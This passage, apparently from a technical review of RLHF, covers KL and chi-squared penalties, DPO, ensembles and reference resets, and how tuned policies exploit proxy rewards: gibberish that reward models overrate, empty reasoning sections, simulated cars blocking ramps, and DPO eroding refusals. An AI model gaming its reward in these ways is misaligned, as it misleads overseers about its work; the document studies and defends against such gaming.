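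r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so log Z cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l to the same prompt, the difference is

m = β log [π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log [π(l) / π_ref(l)]

The predicted probability that people prefer w to l is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Each update raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l, weighted by β/(1 + eᵐ). This weight is largest when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Training does not require sampling from the policy.

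At β = 0.1, the policy must increase the odds of w over l by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, to predict a 90% preference. If the data contain each pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the predicted preference approaches 100%, however far the policy has already moved. IPO instead uses the loss (m − 1)², which is lowest at a fixed margin.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs even without a reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often at first and then less often. With small values of β, most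 of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form that suits best-of-n, had a similar error. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve. IPO over-optimised less than the other two losses, and the smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. This last result can be reconciled with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO one network serves as both policy and reward model, and larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

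Training statistics were almost no help in choosing a checkpoint. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs showed any clear relation to the win rate. One reason is that the loss covers only responses in the dataset. Suppose that two people disagree about responses A and B, so the data contain each preference once, and that the reference model gives A and B equal probability. Any policy that keeps them equal minimises the loss, even one that gives each a probability of one in a million and the rest to a response C that nobody has judged. A KL-penalised policy that did this would sample C constantly during training and be penalised for it, but DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so it never samples C.

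Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed how harmful such shifts can be. The loss falls whenever the gap between w and l widens, even if both become less likely. In the simplest experiments, the researchers trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers:

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
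| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The cause is how a network represents words. Each word has a vector of numbers, and training moves the output in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If those words are "No" and "Never", the subtraction cancels the negative meaning they share, and the difference may point towards "Yes".

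The same effect made a model less safe when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another moved probability from refusals to harmful answers.

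Filtering the training data prevented the fall in the refusal rate and raised it instead. The researchers scored each pair by how similarly the network represented its two responses, and trained on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar. Adding a likelihood loss on the preferred responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

A falling probability for preferred responses is not always a bad sign. Razin and colleagues accept that it may often be harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. Rafailov and colleagues argue in their 2024 study that some fall is necessary. The reference model has usually learned from the preferred responses, so any policy that moves away from it will tend to make them less likely. Win rates at first improved as this probability fell. The two studies differ less than they seem to, because the harm depends on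 which responses gain the lost probability. Finding that out requires reading or testing samples.

### Setting n, β or a stopping point

Best-of-n is the cheapest place to start, even for a tuner who intends to train. Suppose that a tuner has a reward model trained on 30,000 comparisons and draws 1,000 responses to each of 400 prompts from the reference model. One pool is enough for every smaller n, because the average winner over all possible subsets of n responses can be calculated exactly. People then rate the winners at several values of n. The numbers in this example are invented, with gains in standard deviations of the ratings:

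| n | KL | d | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.78 |

Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives R/d = α − bd, which is linear in d. Here R/d falls from 0.70 at n = 4 to 0.37 at n = 256, so b is about 0.25 and α about 0.90. The predicted peak is at d = 1.8, or 3.2 nats, which is n = 70. The tuner should use n = 16 instead, because it gives 94% of the best gain with less than a quarter of the generations, and 400 ratings, with a standard error of about 0.05, can barely distinguish the two.

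If generating 16 responses per request takes too much compute, the tuner can train a policy instead. For normally distributed rewards, setting β to σ/√(2K) gives an optimal policy with divergence K, where σ is now the standard deviation of the proxy reward among responses to the same prompt. With σ = 0.8 and K = 1.84, β is about 0.42. This is only a starting value, because the trained policy will probably not reach the optimum and may diverge far more for the same reward. People should first check the policy's responses when its average proxy score matches that of best-of-16, a gain of about 1.4 on the proxy's scale. Training can continue past that point as long as people's ratings improve.

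A second reward model can help monitor the policy between human checks. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. When the first model's score keeps rising and the second's stalls, the policy is exploiting errors that only the first model makes. This method misses errors that both models learned from similar data, a weakness shared by reward ensembles.

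Suppose people compare each of four checkpoints with the reference model 400 times. They prefer the checkpoint in 58%, 64%, 66% and 61% of comparisons, at KL divergences of 4, 16, 36 and 64 nats respectively. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the difference between the second and third checkpoints could be noise. The tuner should keep the second, which has moved less than half as far in KL and has probably lost less of what the reward does not measure. That checkpoint then needs testing on new prompts, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. Google's translation engineers saw a gain of this kind for German disappear on the test set. If no checkpoint is good enough, the tuner can repeat the run with β halved or doubled.

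With DPO, the tuner has no separate proxy score to follow, so they should save checkpoints several times during the first pass through the data, for a few values of β. They should also remove pairs whose responses are nearly the same before training. If the preferred responses become much less likely during a run, training should pause until someone has read what the policy now writes instead.

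## Dealing with reward errors that the penalty does not stop

A policy can stay close to the reference model and still exploit the proxy reward. The KL penalty grows with how often the policy produces an unusual output, but only with the logarithm of how rare that output was under the reference model, while the proxy may overrate it by any amount. Suppose the reference model writes a piece of nonsense once in a million responses, and the policy writes it once in a hundred but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2 sampling. If the proxy scores the nonsense 1,000 points too high, the average proxy reward rises by about 10.

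The penalty also does not help when the proxy wrongly scores two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the proxy alone then determines which of the two the tuned model is more likely to produce. A tuner can respond to such errors with a different penalty or a better reward, depending on how large the errors are and which outputs they affect.

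### Errors that only waste effort

Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an error that averages zero. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, outputs with a proxy score of u have an average true reward of

μ + (u − μ) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where μ is the average reward. The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. It is always above zero, which is why, as noted earlier, such noise exaggerates improvements but does not reverse them. Researchers call this the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

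The same holds for KL-penalised training. The tilted distribution multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When the true reward V and the error X are independent, the two factors act separately, so V has the same distribution as if the tuner had optimised the true reward at the same β, and the error only adds divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the true reward rises without limit as β falls if it has no upper limit, the errors are independent of it, and extreme errors are rare enough.

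### A large proxy gain at almost no divergence

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any average proxy reward and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves that reward at that divergence.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, and scales down the probability of everything else to compensate. Outputs above the threshold then add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

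(c/t) × log [(c/t) / P(score > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so raising t shrinks the divergence towards zero while the gain stays at c or more.

Suppose the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has a standard deviation of 1.73, and the threshold c is 10. Errors above a high threshold average 1.5 times that threshold, so the proxy gain is 15.

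| Threshold | Share above it, reference model | Share above it, policy | Proxy gain | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 907,000 | 10% | 15 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 907 million | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 907 billion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |

The true reward does not change if it is independent of the error. Even without independence, a normally distributed true reward can rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.02, because the rise cannot exceed σ√(2 KL). Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. No value of β prevents it, because the sum Z in the tilted distribution is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum.

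Selecting outputs by their proxy score has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of outputs above a proxy threshold returns to the reference model's average as the threshold keeps rising. Best-of-n with a very large n would behave similarly.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A policy gradient strengthens only outputs that the policy samples, and no training run samples an output that occurs once in 907 billion responses. The danger is greater if a series of less extreme exploits leads to such an output. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both keep growing during training, and then the true reward may grow too.

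### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous.

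Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best sequence they found was a very poor exploit. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats, more than best-of-60,000, and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light tails in the total score do not strictly prove light tails in the error.

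Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain why the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the quality of the output. They give an example in which such dependence makes stricter selection lower the average true reward, even though the proxy has light tails and is right on average at every level of quality. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true reward is more than one point from the average, but for the mediocre rest it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Outputs with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average true reward of 0.74. The average falls to 0.57 at a threshold of 2 and to 0.36 at a threshold of 5, because almost every output with such a high score is a mediocre one with a large positive error.

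The total amount of noise in a proxy reward therefore matters less than which outputs receive it. Heavy tails remain a risk when the reward is a measured quantity that can take extreme values, such as trading profit.

### Charging more for rare outputs

The chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm in the KL divergence with the probability ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − 1

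The average is again over the policy's samples. Because a ratio grows much faster than its logarithm, the two divergences treat rare outputs very differently:

| Change to one output | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

The KL penalty for making the rare output common is about twice as large, and the chi-squared penalty is 900 times as large. In the bottom row of the Student's t example, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the chi-squared divergence is about 900,000.

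Chi-squared also limits how much a quantity's average can differ between the reference model and the policy. If the quantity has a standard deviation of σ over the reference model's outputs, the two averages differ by at most σ√χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and does not require a normal distribution. The limit applies to the proxy's error too, so the error measured on the reference model's samples can be used to bound the average error on the policy's samples. If the proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the reference model's outputs and χ² is 3, its average error on the policy's outputs is at most 0.2.

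With a penalty of β/2 times χ², the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as likely as before, whereas the tilted distribution with the same β allows a factor of up to 22,000. When β is large enough that no output drops to zero, the true reward rises by exactly the covariance of the proxy and true rewards, divided by β. In the earlier four-sentence example, this penalty can reach a true reward of 1.25 with 6% gibberish, while a KL penalty that gives the same proxy reward leaves 15% gibberish and a true reward of 0.52.

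*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) extends the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). It proves that, for a class of tails that can be heavier than exponential, capping the Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. This rules out the catastrophic case, but the gain in proxy reward can still come entirely from reward errors.

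### Correlated proxies

Optimising a proxy can be unsafe even when it correlates with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the reference model's outputs. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference model. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times while cars behave as human drivers do. Simulated cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck.

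They prove that, with both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The proof follows in one step from the σ√χ² limit. With both rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the part of the proxy left after subtracting r times the true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so it can contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain. If r is 0.6 and χ² is 0.25, this maximum is 0.4. A proxy gain of 0.5 then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 0.17, while a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen.

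This guarantee allows errors to depend on quality and does not require them to be normally distributed, so it is much more relevant to real reward models than the theorem for independent errors. But applying it requires measuring r, and a sample of a few hundred outputs can easily miss a rare error that would lower r.

A more serious limit is that, in practice, the guarantee covers only policies within a nat or two of the reference model. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so χ² is never less than exp(KL) − 1. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, which reinforcement learning on language models can easily exceed, χ² is at least 22,000. With an r of 0.6, the proxy gain would then have to reach 119 standard deviations for the guarantee to be informative.

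Laidlaw and colleagues tested both divergences with a language model and in simulated control tasks. For tasks with many steps, they also compared two versions of the penalty. One is based on the difference between the policies' choices in each situation. The other is based on the difference between their occupancies, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The two versions are the same for a chatbot giving one response. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

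| | Language model | Blood glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72,600 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599,000 |
| KL on choices | 16.81 | −73,400 |
| Chi-squared on choices | 16.94 | −74,800 |
| KL on occupancy | Same as on choices | −48,900 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | Same as on choices | −47,600 |

For the language model, either penalty prevented the collapse, and chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between runs with KL (0.27). In the glucose task, where slightly smaller insulin doses add up to dangerous blood sugar levels, comparing occupancy mattered far more than the choice of divergence. That result is a reason to reconsider the usual penalty for models that act over many steps. The researchers chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which is not normally available for tuning, although chi-squared also tended to work over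 a wider range of weights.

### Pessimism in preference training and sampling

Pessimism means assuming a low reward wherever the data leave the reward uncertain. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds pessimism into direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its method, χPO, changes only one function, replacing the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. This combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty and still needs no separate reward model.

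With n comparisons, the policy learned by χPO provably falls short of any given policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the given policy from the reference model. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose responses the reference model produces reasonably often. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C of any policy the network could represent, which may be very large.

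Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives a decent answer half the time, and that two other answers, one excellent and one terrible, each have probability 1/(2n). The n comparisons may well include neither, which leaves the reward model with no evidence about which is better. If it scores the terrible answer above the excellent one, then with 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, DPO gives the terrible answer 96% of the time and χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time. Raising β to 0.15 would cut DPO's figure to under 3%, so this failure comes from a badly chosen β. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that sometimes no β is good enough for DPO.

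The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the penalised optimum, and that the rewards implied by the network's probabilities stay within a fixed range. The theorem's constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, so nobody can use it to calculate how many comparisons to collect. The ideal β depends on C, which is unknown.

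Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same penalty without any training. They first show that best-of-n must eventually fail. A larger n makes the samples more likely to include a good response, but the possible loss from proxy errors grows with √n. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but has the highest possible proxy score, best-of-8,192 returns a worthless response 56% of the time.

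The alternative draws samples from the reference model, uses them to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula, and accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, so worthless ones stay at about 0.1% or less however many samples the program draws. The guarantee assumes that the reward's average squared error is small on the reference model's samples and that β suits that error.

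They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample, with an uncertainty of about one point.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
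| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented harm from the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but kept n fixed at 8,192. A smaller n would have avoided some of the loss with OASST. Switching to a better reward model raised accuracy much more than switching to the pessimistic method.

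### Asking several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, on the theory that their scores will differ more on strange outputs than on ordinary ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the usual ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

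Suppose three reward models score a good answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an exploit at 0.5, 1.0 and 5.0. The exploit has the higher mean, 2.17 to 2.00. The good answer scores higher if we use the minimum instead, 1.9 to 0.5, or subtract a tenth of the variance from the mean, 2.00 to 1.76. If all three models score the exploit at about 5, it scores higher than the good answer under all three rules.

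*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measured the benefit of ensembles using a larger gold reward model. Best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt produced no over-optimisation under the minimum or variance rule, but it did under the mean rule when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. These results support using a weaker penalty with an ensemble rather than dropping the penalty.

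Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models make a better ensemble when they start from separately pretrained networks than when they differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate exploitation, because all their members shared some errors.

Ensembles whose members share one pretrained network take less compute, but they give up the kind of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter network three output layers and reached a gold reward similar to that of three full reward models. Other teams give each member small add-on weights (LoRA), which were more effective than separate output layers in one comparison cited in *UMM-RM* (2025).

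The variance rule also depends on disagreement being a sign of error, and the evidence for that is weak. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members being too similar, since all were fine-tuned from the same language model.

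### Penalising uncertainty within one reward model

A single reward model can also estimate uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* argues that it should output a distribution of plausible rewards instead of one number, since the rules for combining ensembles are heuristics that give little guidance on how to choose their settings. One way to turn the distribution back into a score is to suppose that an adversary changes it to minimise the average reward plus τ for each nat of change. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the adversary lowers the mean to m − s²/τ and the change adds s²/(2τ), so the score is m − s²/(2τ). This is the variance rule again, with a clear meaning for its multiplier. It still depends on a realistic estimate of s².

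*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures uncertainty by how unusual a response looks inside the reward model. The reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the method penalises the distance between that list and the lists for ordinary responses from the fine-tuned model. Distances count for more in directions where ordinary responses vary little. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty can ignore changes of wording that don't change the list. However, it also misses exploits whose lists resemble those of ordinary responses.

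The strongest claim comes from *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which fine-tunes an ordinary proxy to be pessimistic and reports that PPO then needs no KL penalty. With the ordinary proxy, the policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than the one trained without it. In that experiment, then, a pessimistic reward could replace the penalty as a defence against reward errors. The result does not show that pessimism can also replace the penalty's other function, which is to preserve abilities that no reward measures.

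### Limits on components, labels and scores

When the proxy is a weighted sum of several scores, raising each score may help only up to a point. Longer answers may be better until they become rambling. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to hold each score at the level where raising it stops helping, by adjusting the weights during training. If the target for a length score is 0.70 and the policy reaches 0.75, the weight on length falls, and it can become negative if the score stays too high. A fixed weight, such as the one on user ratings in OpenAI's sycophantic update, would keep rewarding increases beyond the target.

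Someone has to find the targets by measuring the true reward, and the right target for one component can depend on the others. The policy can also reach a target in the wrong way, for example by padding an answer to the desired length with repetition.

Label smoothing corrects a fault in how reward models learn from comparisons. Suppose one response won its only comparison, while another won 90 out of 100 against the same opponent. The Bradley–Terry loss gives the second a lead of log 9, or 2.2 points. For the first, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so a flexible network trained for long enough ranks it above the second, despite the weaker evidence. Replacing the label "certainly better" with "80% likely to be better" caps the first response's lead at log 4, or 1.4 points.

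In 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed moving each label gradually towards the reward model's prediction, with an update after every pass through the data. The model learns frequently compared responses quickly, so their labels barely change. The labels for rarely compared responses soften before the model can fit the original ones. The method removes errors that come from too little data, but not biases that the labellers share.

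Capping the proxy is simpler still. In the Student's t example with a threshold of 10,000, a cap of 10 points reduces the gain from exploitation from 15 to about 0.01. The program has to cap each output's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average instead leaves the heavy tail in place, and the best policies then end up with the same true reward as the reference model.

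A sigmoid function gives a smoother cap. It converts a response's reward lead over a fixed comparison response into the Bradley–Terry probability that the response is preferred. Leads of 4 and 8 points become 98.2% and 99.97%, so the policy gains almost nothing by extending a lead that is already large. But a cap also hides real differences among the best outputs, and it can do harm if extreme results matter. Kwa and colleagues note that when a trading program's rewards are capped, making a huge loss even larger does not reduce its reward.

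### Refitting the reward on what the policy now writes

These repairs all use comparisons the tuner already has. New comparisons of the policy's outputs can correct errors that all the reward models share, because people then judge the outputs that exploit those errors. Suppose an exploit appears in one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses. A set of 30,000 paired comparisons of those responses would contain about six examples. Once the policy produces the exploit 15% of the time, 1,000 new comparisons would contain about 300. The refitted reward model can then learn to score the exploit low, provided the labellers recognise the fault.

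Huang and colleagues cite the success of this kind of online training as evidence that over-optimisation comes from gaps in the data, but they also say such training is too costly for many settings. The new comparisons should supplement the old ones, since a reward model fitted only to the latest outputs can lose accuracy on ordinary text and let the policy return to an earlier exploit.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy after each stage is cheaper because it needs no labels, but in theory it should not help. As shown earlier, k stages with a penalty of β have the same optimum as one stage with a penalty of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this and found that resets reached about the proxy reward that the theory predicts, but a significantly higher true reward than a single stage. The paper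 attributes the difference to the path training takes, since the optimum is the same in both cases. Anyone who tries resets should keep the original model for comparison, because each reset removes the penalty for what the policy has already lost.

### Finding the error before choosing a repair

These experiments use different proxies, policies and gold models, so their results cannot be used to rank the repairs. Someone tuning a policy can learn more from its own outputs. The test suggested earlier for a new proxy can also be run on a recent checkpoint, with people comparing the samples that the proxy scores highest with random ones. If the high-scoring samples are no better, the policy is exploiting the proxy, and two further checks on the bad high-scoring samples can help decide what to do.

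The first check on faulty outputs that earn a high reward is to score them with a second reward model, built on a separately pretrained network. If the second model gives them low scores, an ensemble that takes the minimum of the two scores would catch the error. If it also gives them high scores, the two models probably share the error, and whoever is tuning the model needs to collect new comparisons or add an explicit rule against the fault.

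The other check is to compare the bad outputs' scores with those of the reference model's outputs. If the bad outputs score higher than almost anything the reference model writes, a cap near the top of the reference model's range removes most of the incentive to produce them. If their scores are ordinary, a cap does nothing. Any repair should then beat an earlier checkpoint from the original run, which needs no further training and is usually closer to the reference model.

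## Reasoning models with checkable rewards: whether to keep the penalty

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Developers usually train such models with a verifiable reward, and many leave out the KL penalty. Whether that is wise depends on how well the check itself protects against over-optimisation, and on whether anyone needs anything the check does not cover.

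### What an answer check leaves open

The KL penalty limits the damage from errors in the proxy reward and preserves what the reference model learned from data. A verifiable reward weakens the first reason for the penalty, because a wrong answer gets no reward however persuasive the text around it.

This protection comes from having an answer the model did not produce. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tested rewards that use no known answers. One common version samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. Accuracy often rose at first and then fell sharply, as the model began to give the same final answer to batches of different problems. A KL penalty is a poor substitute for the missing answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that when the reward was the model's own confidence, a penalty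 with β = 0.005 only moderately slowed the collapse.

Even when the correct answer is known, the check covers only the end of the response. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), some responses had the required format but an empty reasoning section. The researchers added a reward for length, and some responses then contained extra empty sections. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) compared checking the answer, checking the reasoning, and checking both. When only the answer was checked, the reasoning was no longer reliably factual, and the model got fewer answers right than when both were checked. When only the reasoning was checked, responses grew longer until the computer ran out of memory after about 500 steps.

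Nor does an answer check reward variety among correct solutions.

### The case for dropping it

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a short argument for dropping the penalty. When developers tune a model on human preferences, they want to change its behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model. But a model learning to write long chains of thought may move far from its starting point, so *DAPO* treats the penalty as unnecessary.

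The recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's earlier run on the same model had reached 47% with twice as many training steps. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%, and the researchers raised this to 50% by adding five changes one at a time, but removing the penalty was not one of them. The experiment shows that a model can do very well without a penalty, but not that removing it helped.

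The recipe also preserves variety in another way. PPO and GRPO limit how far a token's probability can rise before the program draws new samples, usually to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. *DAPO* raises the limit to 1.28 times the old value, a change called Clip-Higher. After ten rounds of maximum increases, the rare token would reach 0.12 instead of 0.06. Clip-Higher kept the policy's entropy higher and added two points to the AIME score.

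The theory of the tilted distribution only partly supports the claim that a reasoning model has to move far from the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, restricting it to its correct answers gives a distribution with a divergence of log(1/p) from the reference model. For a problem solved once in 100 attempts, that is 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0046, while the average reward rises by 0.99. A small penalty therefore does not prevent the model from learning the right answers.

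In practice, policies change much more than the reward requires, and the changes add up over thousands of tokens. If a policy diverges by 0.06 nats per token over a response of 8,000 tokens, the total is 480 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is then 0.48, almost half the reward of 1 for a correct answer, while at β = 0.0001 it is about 0.05. The same β can therefore produce a negligible penalty for short answers and a severe one for long answers, so developers who disagree about "a KL penalty" may have penalties of very different sizes in mind.

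### The case for a small penalty

In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reply that the argument for removing the penalty often applies to models with no supervised fine-tuning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent chains of thought. Under GRPO without a penalty, its entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the drop, as did Clip-Higher and an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a target. They adopted the penalty and Clip-Higher together because the bonus needed a carefully chosen target.

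This comparison shows that the penalty is one of several remedies for falling entropy, but not how much it adds once Clip-Higher is in place. The visual-spatial study gives stronger evidence for the penalty. Training easily collapsed without it, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The researchers suggest that this may be specific to their kind of problem. *KairosVL* (2026), which trained a model to interpret time series, got its best results by using the penalty while the model learned to recognise patterns and removing it while the model learned to reason.

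A penalty this small has almost no effect on the optimum, so any benefit must come from steadier training, as in the protein experiment. The choice of estimator may contribute, since using K3 in the loss, as the NVIDIA team did, in effect penalises forward KL for each token.

### Resetting the reference model

Even a small penalty can hold back a long training run. ProRL, a method that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, addresses this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover ProRL, explains that with a fixed reference, training stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence dominates the objective.

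*Scaling Up RL* describes how such resets worked in practice. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs. When the researchers extended the first run unchanged, its score on programming problems fell sharply. They instead replaced the reference model, cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients and continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. Later resets followed a plateau or a sudden jump in divergence. Overall, average accuracy on single attempts rose by a reported 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding.

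Each reset also cleared the optimiser, so the experiment does not show which of the two changes restored progress. Later runs also added new data, a penalty for responses that failed to end, and more samples per problem, so the final gains can only be attributed to all the changes together.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a cleaner comparison, using a learned reward. It tested resets against lowering β in stages, which changes the optimum in the same way. The staged method kept the original reference model and divided β by i in stage i. It beat a constant β, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to resets holding the policy near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty towards the original model does not do. It is unclear whether the same holds for verifiable rewards.

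A regularly refreshed reference still helps prevent sudden changes in the policy, though not slow drift away from the original model. This is enough for some purposes, such as training a model to reason more briefly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

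### When the starting model is weak

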